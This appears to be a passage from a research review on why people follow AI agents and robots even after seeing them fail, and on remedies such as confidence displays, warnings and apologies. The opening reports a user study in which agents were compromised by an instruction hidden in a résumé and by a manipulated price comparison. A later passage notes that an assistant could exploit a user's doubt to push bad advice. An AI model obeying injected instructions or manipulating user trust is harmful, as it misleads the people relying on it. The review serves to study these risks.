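In a much larger study, *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked people directly whether they had noticed anything. Each of the 303 participants completed three of nine realistic tasks with an agent, without being told that it had gone wrong. One agent ranked job applicants while following an instruction hidden in a résumé. Another helped with travel plans and inflated the price of one option to favour a competitor.

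Afterwards, participants were asked whether anything about the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable. Among those who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% said yes or were unsure. Only 2.7% of participants both noticed a problem and correctly explained what had gone wrong. More prominent warnings raised the rate of noticing to 20% and 25%. Before the tasks, about three-quarters of participants had felt confident they could spot problems with AI.

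Recognising that a task was risky did little to help participants notice problems. They rated the medical scenario, in which the agent wrote a misleading report, as the most serious of the nine, but only 7.3% noticed anything wrong with it. Every scenario contained an attack, so the study can't show how many people would have reported something odd about an honest agent. Some attacks were also hard to detect from the agent's output. For example, only someone who read the résumés closely could tell whether a ranking of job applicants reflected their qualifications or a hidden note.

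## Why people follow an agent they have just seen fail

Most people in Li and colleagues' study noticed nothing wrong with their compromised agent, so they had no reason to stop using it. In a Georgia Tech experiment, however, 13 people watched a robot get lost on the way to a conference room, and all 13 followed the same robot to get out when a smoke alarm went off a few minutes later.

### The smoke-filled building

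In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had 26 people each follow a robot to a conference room. The robot guided half of them well, but for the other half it went into the wrong room and circled twice before it reached the right one. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the robot was labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, and a hidden researcher controlled it.

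Participants then closed the door, filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which now had bright red lights and was pointing with white arms to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had come in through, but all 26 followed the robot.

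Another 16 people took part in smaller trials with other kinds of failure. For several of them, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. During the emergency, the robot pointed six of the 16 to a dark room with furniture partly blocking the doorway. Gizmodo reports that two of the six squeezed past a couch into the room, two stood beside the robot until researchers came to get them, and two left by the emergency exit.

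Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 people followed the robot, two waited with it and three took the marked exit. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) reports that 40 people followed or waited, instead of 39, made up of 27 of the 29 who had seen the robot fail and all 13 who had not.

In the main experiment, following the robot was not clearly a mistake. The exit it pointed to was real, and the way back to the marked door led through smoke. Someone might reasonably suppose that a building's emergency robot knew where the fire was. Only the six people the robot sent to the dark room got a plainly wrong instruction. All 42 people had a robot in front of them, so there is no direct measure of where they would have gone without one. But Georgia Tech Research Institute notes that people in real evacuations sometimes ignore nearby exits and leave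 by the entrance they know, so the robot probably changed where at least some of the 42 went.

The experiment is better evidence about compliance than about trust. Afterwards, 81% of participants agreed that following the robot meant they had trusted it, but Wagner and colleagues suspect that they inferred this from their own behavior. All six participants in the dark-room trial, including the two who had climbed into the room, said they wouldn't trust the robot again.

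### The same kind of failure on a screen

The researchers had expected people to refuse, because most people had refused in their simulations. *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, by Robinette, Howard and Wagner, describes one of these simulations, in which online workers moved through a virtual office. A robot with an emergency guide sign led them to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour through another room. Participants then read that a fire alarm had sounded and that they would not survive unless they got out quickly. They had 30 seconds, shown on a countdown. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, and a clearly visible sign pointed to another exit about as far away.

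In the emergency, 71% of the 56 people whose robot had gone straight to the meeting room followed it, compared with 24% of the 58 whose robot had taken the detour. If each person in the smoke-filled building had also had a 24% chance of following the robot after its bad start, the chance of all 13 doing so would have been less than one in 100 million. The physical experiment's small size therefore can't explain the reversal.

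In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), the same three researchers had people go through two mazes and decide before each one whether to use a robot guide. Poor guidance in the first maze cut self-reported trust by 53%. Trust and the decision to use the robot correlated at 0.745, which is higher than in Pharmer and colleagues' ship experiments. People reported their trust after deciding, though, so some may have inferred it from their decision here too.

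The link between trust and use also depended on what people stood to lose. In one version of the maze task, they could earn up to an extra dollar by getting out fast. In another, they were asked to imagine they would die unless they found the exit in time. Wagner and colleagues report that one failure reduced use of the robot by 50% in the survival version, about as much as it reduced trust. In the bonus version, use fell by only 30%, although trust fell too. Judging by their comments, people who kept using a robot they distrusted thought it was better than no guide.

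Even on a screen, people followed a failing robot for a long time if they couldn't tell that it was failing. In a pilot study, one robot searched every part of a maze except the part with the exit, then started again, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. The researchers dropped that kind of failure and kept two that people recognised sooner.

### A virtual building in flames

A virtual-reality study led by the University of California, Merced, and published in *Computers in Human Behavior* produced a result between these extremes. Nearly three in five participants followed a robot into danger after watching it lose its way and admit its mistakes, according to Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026). A Korean news report by 홍 (2026), *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* ("Three in five ignored the exit and headed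 into the flames at a robot's word"), gives the main numbers.

About 300 university students wore virtual reality headsets that showed a detailed copy of the laboratory they were sitting in. A robot guided them through a virtual building, went the wrong way twice and admitted its mistakes. The students then faced either a simulated fire or a simulated shooting. In the fire, a device around the neck gave off the smell of smoke and a heater blew warm air. In the shooting, they heard screams and breaking glass. The robot announced an emergency and told them to follow it.

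When a robot directed students toward the flames or the gunfire, 59% obeyed, walking past a safe exit or hiding place. Of those directed by a humanoid robot, 69% obeyed, compared with 49% for a robot that looked less human. If about 100 students met each robot, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 1% of the time. When the robot switched itself off instead of giving directions, every student fled to safety or hid.

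That last group shows what people do without directions, which the experiment in the smoke-filled building did not measure. The students in that group could find safety by themselves, so the robot's instruction must have drawn the others toward the danger.

But the study can't show how many followers the robot lost through its earlier mistakes. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, describes an earlier version of the experiment, involving a shooting, in which the robot made two navigation errors on every tour. Without a comparison group whose robot made no errors, we can't tell whether the 59% who followed it is a steep fall from, say, 90%, or no fall at all.

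| | Simulated office | Smoke-filled building | Virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's earlier failure | Detour through another room | Wrong room, two circles | Lost its way twice, admitted it |
| Signs of danger | Written warning, 30-second countdown | Artificial smoke, real alarm | Fire with heat and smell, or a shooting |
| Alternative to the robot | Marked exit in view | Marked door, back through smoke | Nearby exit or hiding place |
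| Followed after a failure | 24% | 100% (13 people) | 59% |
| Followed without a failure | 71% | 100% (13 people) | No such group |

A UC Merced profile of Holbrook's laboratory mentions a study in which more than half the participants delayed their evacuation because a robot told them to stay. An instruction to stay is easier to obey than one to walk toward a fire, since people often don't leave when an alarm sounds, even if nobody tells them to stay.

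### First aid from a chatbot

In the evacuations, people could walk away from the robot. O'Brien and Hogan's *Can We Trust AI to Save Lives?* describes an experiment by Grace and colleagues (2025) in which people had much less choice. University participants, who did not know quite what to expect, walked into a room and found a mannequin bleeding from the shoulder. An early version of ChatGPT acted as an emergency operator on a voice call and told them how to give first aid. Participants mostly followed its instructions.

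Eighty percent of the human-AI teams failed the first-aid tasks. Yet the participants trusted the AI and felt confident, even when its instructions were inaccurate and could have killed a real patient.

O'Brien and Hogan blame the AI's leading role, which they think made people rely on it more and hid how badly things were going. That is plausible, but a high failure rate doesn't establish it, because untrained people might also have failed with a human operator on the line or with an AI that only offered suggestions. Current models are also far more capable, so the 80% failure rate is a poor guide to how often such a team would fail now.

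The first-aid participants probably complied for a different reason from the people in the smoke-filled building. Someone who doesn't know how to treat a wound can't tell that an instruction is wrong, and a mannequin doesn't visibly get worse when it is treated badly. These participants were more like the laptop users in Lit and colleagues' study, who followed bad security advice when they knew too little to recognise it. Most people in the smoke-filled building, by contrast, reported noticing the robot's earlier mistake.

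### Whether people saw another way out

Wagner and colleagues treat the decision to follow a robot as a judgement about risk. In its simplest form, the risk is

$$R = p \times L$$

where $p$ is the probability that the robot will let the person down and $L$ is what the person would lose. People should follow only if $R$ is below the amount of risk they are willing to accept. A visible failure raises $p$, so the model predicted that people would refuse the robot in the smoke-filled building, as most had in the simulation.

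Following a robot that has failed can still make sense if the alternative seems riskier. Someone who thinks the robot has a 30% chance of leading her wrong, and the smoky hallway a 40% chance of leading to the fire, should follow the robot. In the simulated office, people had little reason to fear the exit the sign pointed to, so a much smaller loss of confidence in the robot was enough to make them stop following it.

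Many people in the smoke may not have made any such comparison. In the survey, many said they hadn't noticed the exit sign and had focused almost entirely on the robot. Wagner and colleagues concede that these people may not have realised they had a choice, in which case following the robot was not a decision to trust it. But they had come in through the marked doorway a few minutes earlier, so they must have known of at least one other way out.

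The virtual-reality experiment deals with this explanation better. In the version Holbrook and colleagues describe, the robot told participants they could go anywhere and gave them two minutes to explore the first building. It then asked them to lead the way out by any exit they liked, and explained that any visible exit would work in later buildings too. During the shooting, participants saw other people escape through nearby exits. It is therefore unlikely that they followed the robot because they didn't know of other exits.

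People who followed the robot may still have overlooked an exit when it mattered. A robot that is talking and moving attracts more attention than one that has switched itself off. The headsets recorded where people looked, so the researchers could compare followers who looked at an exit but passed it with those who never looked at one.

### Urgency and fear

Time pressure alone doesn't explain why far more people followed the failed robot in the smoke-filled building than in the simulated evacuation, since only the simulation had a 30-second countdown. Raising the imagined stakes made people more careful. In the maze experiments, people were about 15% less likely to use the robot from the start when their character's survival was at stake than when they could earn a bonus.

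Fear may affect trust differently from a deadline. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people who feel in actual danger may trust a faulty robot more, partly because they hand over responsibility for what happens. Wagner and colleagues similarly suggest that stress makes people passive and fixes their attention on the most obvious route. A written warning on a home computer is unlikely to have these effects.

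Fear may not explain why people followed the robot, because several people in the smoke said they didn't feel in immediate danger and still followed it. The virtual-reality study can't settle the question either, since both of its emergencies were meant to be frightening. To test this, researchers would have to vary how alarming the emergency is while keeping the building, the exits and the robot the same.

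The Merced researchers also offer a social explanation. They argue that severe stress narrows people's judgement and strengthens their urge to lean on others, which becomes dangerous when they treat a fallible machine as a well-meaning companion. The higher figure for the humanoid robot fits this explanation, as does the finding that students who already liked robots were more likely to follow, although those students may have thought robots more competent.

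A human appearance can also reduce trust in a robot that makes mistakes. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) report in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* that people become more suspicious of a humanoid robot that makes errors, especially when it is an expressive conversation partner. The two findings are compatible if people can be wary of a robot and still follow it, as the Cargo players obeyed a voice they distrusted.

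### Authority and physical presence

The researchers guessed that the robot became an "authority figure" in the emergency, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute. Its label probably helped, but the robot in the simulated office also had signs identifying it as an emergency guide, and most people ignored it after the detour. If authority explains the difference in how people responded, it must have come from something other than the label.

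In the trials with the broken robot, people may have followed it because they assumed that somebody had fixed it. The experimenter had told them that it had broken down, but she had not told them to ignore it, and when they next saw it, it was lit up and pointing. Their compliance therefore does not necessarily show that they gave the robot more authority than the experimenter. Alhaji and colleagues' participants were similarly willing to start afresh when they met a second robot after the first had caused an explosion.

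Obedience to an authority and a belief that the robot had better information would both lead someone to follow it past an exit. The evacuation experiments can't separate the two because none of them varied the same robot's authority between participants.

People may also find a physically present robot harder to ignore than one on a screen. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it gave the instruction over video. But *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* found that a physical robot and an on-screen one had equal influence on people's identification of threats and on their simulated decisions to kill. This influence was stronger among people who considered the robot intelligent.

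The Merced students also did not need a physical robot beside them to follow it into danger. In the version that Holbrook and colleagues describe, though, participants had first met the real robot in the laboratory, where it told them it would accompany them into the simulation. That meeting may have made the virtual robot seem more present.

### Treating the failure as irrelevant

People may have thought that the robot's getting lost on the way to a meeting had little bearing on whether it could lead them out of a fire. In Lee and See's terms, their trust would then have had high functional specificity. The robot had also eventually found the conference room, so people may have considered it slow but not wrong. In the simulated office, 36% of the people who took the detour said that the robot had done a good job.

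The timing of the errors gives this explanation some support. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that people abandoned the robot only when it made errors during the emergency itself. Two of the six people in the dark-room trial took the exit, compared with none of the 26 in the main experiment. If those six had been no more likely to refuse than the other 26, the chance that both refusals would come from their group would have been about 3%.

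But the dark-room instruction also looked wrong when people received it, because the couch across the doorway was direct evidence that the instruction was bad. An earlier detour is only indirect evidence about the next instruction. To separate the effect of an earlier mistake from the effect of an instruction that looks wrong, the robot would have to make an obvious mistake early in the evacuation and then give an instruction that looks reasonable.

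The simulated office is strong evidence against the idea that people automatically disregard a failure from a different task. There too, the robot failed on the way to a meeting and then offered help in an emergency, and the detour cut the share of people who followed it from 71% to 24%. Smoke and flashing lights might have made the evacuation feel like a more separate task, but in that case the setting would explain much of why people still followed the robot.

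### Whether people thought they were safe

The Georgia Tech researchers also considered explanations that have nothing to do with robots in real fires. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the students may have known they were in no danger, followed the robot to be polite, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. Several participants did explain the risk away as part of the study.

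Wagner and colleagues point out that people followed the robot whether or not they found the emergency realistic. This is weak evidence against these explanations, because all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, so their answers about realism, fear and trust could not be compared with those of people who refused.

All the students whose virtual robot switched off fled or hid, which suggests that they took the danger seriously. But a cooperative participant who knew she was safe might also run from the gunman when she had no robot to follow, and obey the robot when it gave orders, because she was playing along with the experiment. Telling participants that they were free to leave the robot makes this less likely, though a student could still suspect that the experimenter wanted to see what the robot would do next.

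Wagner and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot waited outside a locked university dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Groups did so about 70% of the time. When the researchers disguised it as a food delivery robot, people on their own let it in about 80% of the time. Of the 15 people who recognised that it might be carrying a bomb, 13 let it in. The passers-by didn't know they were in an experiment, so they weren't complying in order to complete it. They also faced no emergency, and the robot asked a favour rather than giving orders. However, they had not seen it fail, and holding a door open takes less commitment than walking toward a fire.

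## What helps users match compliance to current reliability

People who had watched a robot get lost still followed it past an exit, so designers can't assume that users will adjust on their own when an agent becomes less reliable. Outcome feedback and money at stake both helped people resist bad advice in some experiments, but users often have neither. Researchers have therefore tried changing the agent or the system around it.

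### Stating confidence and weaknesses

If an agent marks its doubtful instructions, users can reject those and follow the rest. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of marking them. In their study, 272 people each made 40 judgments about whether someone in California earned more than $80,000 a year, given facts such as education and working hours. One group had no help, and the others saw the predictions of an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some of these groups also saw either a statement that the AI was 80% accurate, its confidence in each prediction, or how often it had been right about similar people. Everyone got outcome feedback.

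To work out the AI's accuracy for similar people, Behzad and colleagues trained a second model, a decision tree, on the AI's mistakes. A decision tree sorts cases into groups using a series of simple questions. The share of each group that the AI had predicted correctly showed where it was weak.

People without AI got 78.0% of the answers right, and those who saw only the AI's predictions got 79.0%. Those who also saw confidence figures got 82.5%, and those who also saw figures for similar people got 81.5%. Both of these groups did better than either the AI or unaided people. The statement about overall accuracy made people more compliant but did not significantly improve their scores.

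The AI was wrong in eight of the 40 cases. Behzad and colleagues chose these eight so that the displayed figure was below 80% in four, which was a useful warning, and above 80% in the other four. The table applies their statistical models to a 37-year-old who got about three-quarters of the practice questions right.

| Chance of following the AI | Prediction only | With confidence | With accuracy for similar people |
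|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 92% | 96% | 96% |
| AI wrong, low figure shown | 63% | 51% | 49% |
| AI wrong, high figure shown | 84% | 94% | 91% |

The figures reduced overreliance when the AI was wrong and unsure, but increased it when the AI was wrong and overconfident. These effects almost cancelled out, so nearly all the improvement in scores came from people following the AI more often when it was right. Behzad and colleagues suggest that the figures for similar people calibrated trust slightly better than the confidence figures, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

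The benefit of such figures during a decline depends on whether the new mistakes come with low or high confidence. At the rates in the table, confidence figures add about 1.3 right answers in 40 while the AI is 80% reliable. If its reliability fell to 60%, they would add about two if all the new mistakes came with low confidence, but only about 0.3 if they all came with high confidence. In both cases the user would get fewer right answers than people who had no AI. A satnav with an outdated map is likely to make high-confidence mistakes, because its map still shows closed roads as open.

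Designers can also warn users that the confidence figures are unreliable. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found in experiments that such warnings helped most participants recognise that an AI was overconfident or underconfident. The warnings lowered trust in the overconfident AI's predictions by about one standard deviation. However, they also lowered trust in the underconfident AI, even though its answers were correct more often than its confidence figures suggested.

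### Uncertain estimates for gig drivers

*Missing Pieces* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is a field study of how gig drivers, who choose their own hours for companies such as Uber and DoorDash, react to uncertainty when their income is at stake. The researchers gave 51 drivers a tool that recommended which hours to work and estimated what they would earn. Each driver was to use one of four versions for seven days, and the drivers rated their trust on five-point scales.

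| Version | Trust before use | Trust during use | Continued reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weekly earnings | 3.34 | 3.16 | 32% |
| Average daily earnings | 3.63 | 3.08 | 60% |
| Range of earnings | 4.18 | 3.52 | 50% |
| Range, with hedged wording | 3.37 | 2.77 | 59% |

The last two columns are estimates from statistical models, so the differences between versions are more informative than the absolute levels. The ranges ran from the 10th to the 90th percentile of past earnings. The hedged version stated what "a driver" would earn on average instead of what "you" would earn.

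The plain range raised initial trust, although Chen and colleagues had expected ranges to reduce it by making the tool's errors more visible. Three of the four drivers interviewed about the ranges said they liked them and paid some attention to the optimistic end. A range meant to convey uncertainty can therefore also draw users' attention to a good outcome.

Drivers were significantly more likely to keep relying on the tool when it gave daily estimates or hedged ranges than when it gave the weekly average, although they did not trust those versions more. But Chen and colleagues counted drivers as no longer relying on the tool if they planned to use it less or failed to complete the next day's survey. Only 33 drivers finished the week, and each version had about 13 drivers, so a few who lost interest in the surveys could have changed the results a lot.

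The drivers were more likely to keep relying on the tool after a day when their earnings matched or exceeded its estimate, even at the same level of trust. Trust did not significantly predict continued reliance.

### Adapting to the user's trust

An assistant could also offer help only when the user's trust seems likely to cause a mistake. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this with doctors making diagnoses and graduates answering science questions. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 10 after each problem. When trust was below 5, the assistant added an explanation supporting its next answer. When trust was above 8, it added reasons why its next answer might be wrong, such as another illness that fitted the symptoms.

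When trust was low, the supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and on whether the AI was overconfident. When trust was high, the counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10% to 23%. Users' final decisions also became more accurate in both cases. Srinivasan and Thomason made people wait 15 seconds so that they would read the supporting explanations, and the wait itself may have produced part of those explanations' benefit.

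A repeat of the experiment on the science questions used a small language model, which generated its own answers and explanations. Underreliance at low trust fell from 65% to 44%, and overreliance at high trust fell from 56% to 42%.

Showing the explanations all the time was less effective. Doctors who always saw supporting explanations made less accurate decisions than doctors who never saw them. With an overconfident AI, people who saw counter-explanations on every question did worse at moments of high trust than people who saw none. They may have stopped reading the counter-explanations closely because every answer came with some.

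A pause can help even without new information. In the science task, making people wait ten seconds before they could accept an answer reduced overreliance when their trust was high. When their trust was low, showing a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not help. The message was false, since the AI did no extra reasoning.

The AI's accuracy stayed at 71% or 64% throughout, so low trust was often an overreaction to a few mistakes. When an AI does get worse, users have good reason to trust it less. A system that responds only to low trust would then give users stronger arguments for its answers just as those answers became less reliable. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate than the user, and suggest comparing trust with the AI's actual ability.

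*CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for such systems, makes this comparison while the system is running:

$$\Delta_t = H_t - M_t$$

The system estimates the user's trust at time $t$ ($H_t$) and how much trust the system deserves ($M_t$). If the gap between them, $\Delta_t = H_t - M_t$, rises above a chosen threshold, the system warns the user and prompts the language model. If the gap falls below minus that threshold, the system treats the user as trusting it too little. For example, if the user's trust stays at 0.75 while $M_t$ drops from 0.80 to 0.50, the gap goes from −0.05 to 0.25. With a threshold of 0.10, the user would get a warning even though her trust had not changed.

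Both estimates are hard to make. Srinivasan and Thomason couldn't infer trust well from people's behaviour, and asking users how much they trust the assistant after every instruction is impractical. An assistant that can detect a user's doubt could also use that ability to push a bad recommendation. Srinivasan and Thomason advise telling users that the assistant is modelling their trust.

### Apologies, promises and explanations

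Trust repair means an apology, explanation or other step meant to restore trust after a failure. Robinette and colleagues tested its timing in their simulated office, where a detour cut the share of people who later followed the robot from 71% to 24%. The robot apologised to some participants, or promised to be a better guide "next time", as soon as they reached the meeting room. It apologised to others, or promised to do better "this time", during the emergency, while asking them to follow it again.

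The early messages had no significant effect. After the late messages, people followed the robot about as often as those whose robot had never taken a detour. Robinette and colleagues suggest that the early promise was vague because there might be no next time, whereas the late promise concerned an immediate decision. The evidence on timing is firmer for promises, because the difference between the early and late apologies could have been chance (p = 0.089). The researchers also excluded people who couldn't remember the robot's message, so the effect on less attentive users is probably smaller.

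None of the late messages showed that the robot had improved. One of them, "This exit is closer", persuaded people even though the marked exit was about the same distance away. The robot's exit was real, so following the robot did no harm in the simulation.

Restoring people's trust in an agent is harmful when its reliability has not recovered. Suppose the robot now gives wrong directions 60% of the time and 100 people have to leave the building. If 24% follow it, about 14 people go the wrong way. If an apology brings the share who follow it back to 71%, about 43 people go the wrong way.

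In Webb, Huang and colleagues' *When Robots Say No* (2025), by contrast, the robot deserved to regain people's trust. In their firefighting game, 38 people searched a burning building with a robot, which refused one request for help. It told half of them only "I'm busy" and told the others, truthfully, that it had to help someone evacuate first. The robot came to help after 30 seconds and then worked normally.

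| Trust (1 to 10) | Before the refusal | Just after | End of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial drop in trust, but trust recovered further with it. A longer questionnaire provides weaker evidence that the explanation helped. Trust was 6.4 points lower after the game than before it without the explanation, and 5.8 points lower with it. Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the 6.4-point fall was statistically significant, but the two falls are nearly the same size. They also didn't test compliance, and players needed the robot for some fires whether they trusted it or not.

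According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises do less to restore people's belief in a robot's ability and integrity as its failures accumulate. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, cite an experiment by Nesset and colleagues in which a robot that failed again after a promise lost more trust than one that had said nothing. Trust gained through a false promise may therefore eventually fall, but only after the user has suffered another failure.

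Tabatabaei and colleagues' experiment shows that a robot can gain trust by acknowledging its failures, even if it keeps failing. A robot arm failed three times while solving puzzles with each of 54 people. It either carried on as if nothing had happened, said that something might have gone wrong, or named the fault, apologised and corrected any misplaced or dropped pieces. People rated the robot as more trustworthy and intelligent when it acknowledged its failures, although it failed just as often. The acknowledgements still helped people know when to check the robot's work.

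*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) reports that people generally preferred chatbot apologies that explained the mistake, but disagreed about what kind of apology was appropriate when the chatbot had made something up. For a user deciding whether to follow the next instruction, the most useful apology would include the cause of the failure and whether anyone has fixed it.

### A second AI that corrects the adviser

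Another approach is to catch errors before the user acts on them. Suppose the adviser is right with probability $r$, and a checking system corrects a share $c$ of its wrong answers but spoils a share $f$ of its right ones. The reliability of the final advice is then

$$r(1-f) + (1-r)c$$

If a checker corrects 80% of the adviser's wrong advice ($c = 0.8$) and makes 5% of its right advice wrong ($f = 0.05$), an adviser that is right 90% of the time gives correct final advice 93.5% of the time. If the adviser falls to 60%, the final advice is still right 89% of the time, so the user has much less need to adapt. This works only if the checker doesn't deteriorate too, as it could if both systems use the same outdated data.

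Visible corrections can also change whom users trust. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played students planning their courses with a human adviser. In half the versions, the student chose an invalid course and the adviser missed it at first. The adviser then found the error by checking a rule book or consulting an AI, or an AI monitoring the conversation flagged it automatically. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule. Participants then rated how likely they were to use the adviser again, from 1 to 7.

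| | No error | Error, later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser alone | 6.36 | 4.39 |
| Adviser consults the AI | 6.10 | 4.89 |
| AI monitors automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 |

The error reduced trust in the adviser and willingness to return. The drop looks smallest with automatic monitoring, but the differences could be due to chance. Trust in the AI did not rise when it caught the error.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues conclude from the trust ratings that people held the human adviser responsible, but they did not ask participants whom they blamed. The AI was also always right and didn't explain its corrections, which gave people little basis for judging it. Still, the result suggests that correction could backfire, because a student who leaves an adviser after seeing a corrected mistake may end up with one whose mistakes nobody catches.

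### A warning during an actual decline

Unlike these experiments, *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) lowered an agent's reliability and kept it low while people used it. In the study's simulation, 116 people guided a drone along a road with up to 30 checkpoints. At each one, they either let the drone look for potholes or inspected a photograph themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather, but only 50% in bad weather. Okamura and Yamada designed the photographs so that people would be right more than 75% of the time.

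An indicator on the screen always showed the drone's reliability, but people who had only the indicator did not change their behaviour when they were relying too much on the drone.

Four other groups also got a warning if they chose the drone when manual inspection was more accurate and had made the same mistake at one of the previous two checkpoints. The warning was a red triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone's expression or the message "This choice might not be a good idea." The warnings significantly changed people's choices, and one group became significantly better at distinguishing potholes from undamaged road.

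The permanent display may have failed because people stopped looking at it. But constant information can sometimes help. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (2023) cites an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which showing continually updated confidence led to better calibration than showing a figure for overall reliability. The paper still proposes giving cues selectively, because of Okamura and Yamada's result.

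| Remedy | Reliability during the experiment | Measure of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence or known weaknesses | AI constant at 80% | Compliance |
| Uncertain earnings estimates | Fixed set of past earnings | Intended reliance |
| Trust-adaptive explanations and pauses | AI constant at 71% or 64% | Compliance |
| Late apology or promise | One detour, then a real exit | Compliance |
| Explanation of a refusal | One refusal, then normal | None |
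| Corrective AI | AI always right, adviser erred once | Intention to return |
| Warning when the user relies too much | Fell from 90% to 50% | Reliance |

The warning therefore has the best evidence for use while reliability is declining, though that evidence comes from a single experiment in which the decline had an obvious cause. Okamura and Yamada's system also had correct information about when the drone had become worse than the user, which many real systems lack. A navigation company would have to get that information, for example by testing each update on routes it has already checked or by acting on drivers' corrections.

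Rodriguez (2023), in *"Good Enough" Agents*, describes the more drastic alternative of deliberately making an agent less reliable. In two experiments with over 500 people each, explanations and user controls sometimes led people to trust a recommender system too much, and lower reliability reduced this problem. Visible mistakes may keep users in the habit of judging for themselves. But this approach also gives more people bad advice, which is hard to justify when a pause or a warning might have the same effect.

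### Whether calibration is the right aim

Benk and Sokol object to trust calibration as a general aim for AI-assisted decisions. They distinguish small-world problems, where someone can list the options, possible outcomes and goals, from large-world problems, where some of these are unknown or unknowable. Finding the shorter of two trails is a small-world problem, while deciding whether to keep hiking in a thunderstorm is closer to a large-world one.

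Benk and Sokol first argue that following an AI is only one way to deal with uncertainty. The hiker at the fork could also wait for the fog to clear, turn back or call someone with more experience. An experiment that measures only whether she accepts the AI's recommendation leaves out the choice between these strategies. They also argue that the AI may influence what people want, and so change the standard for judging its advice. They would therefore like AI to help people set out their goals and alternatives, as well as choose among them.

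They argue that researchers can use decision theory to define appropriate reliance more rigorously only once somebody has settled what the problem is. They also concede that judging a decision by its process might mean calling the hiker's choice successful despite her head injury.

Choosing a strategy also requires calibration, because a hiker can't sensibly decide between following the AI, phoning someone and turning back without some idea of how reliable the AI is. If its trail data have become outdated and she doesn't realise, she may choose the wrong strategy as well as the wrong path. Large decisions also depend on many narrow factual questions, such as whether a bridge is still standing, and an agent can become less reliable on those even when nobody can say what the best overall decision would be.

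The objection is still a reason not to treat calibrated trust as proof of a good decision, and to prefer some remedies to others. A confidence figure of 98% for "the left path is shorter" would have encouraged the hiker to take that path, while a counter-explanation that it had no shelter would have given her a reason to wait.
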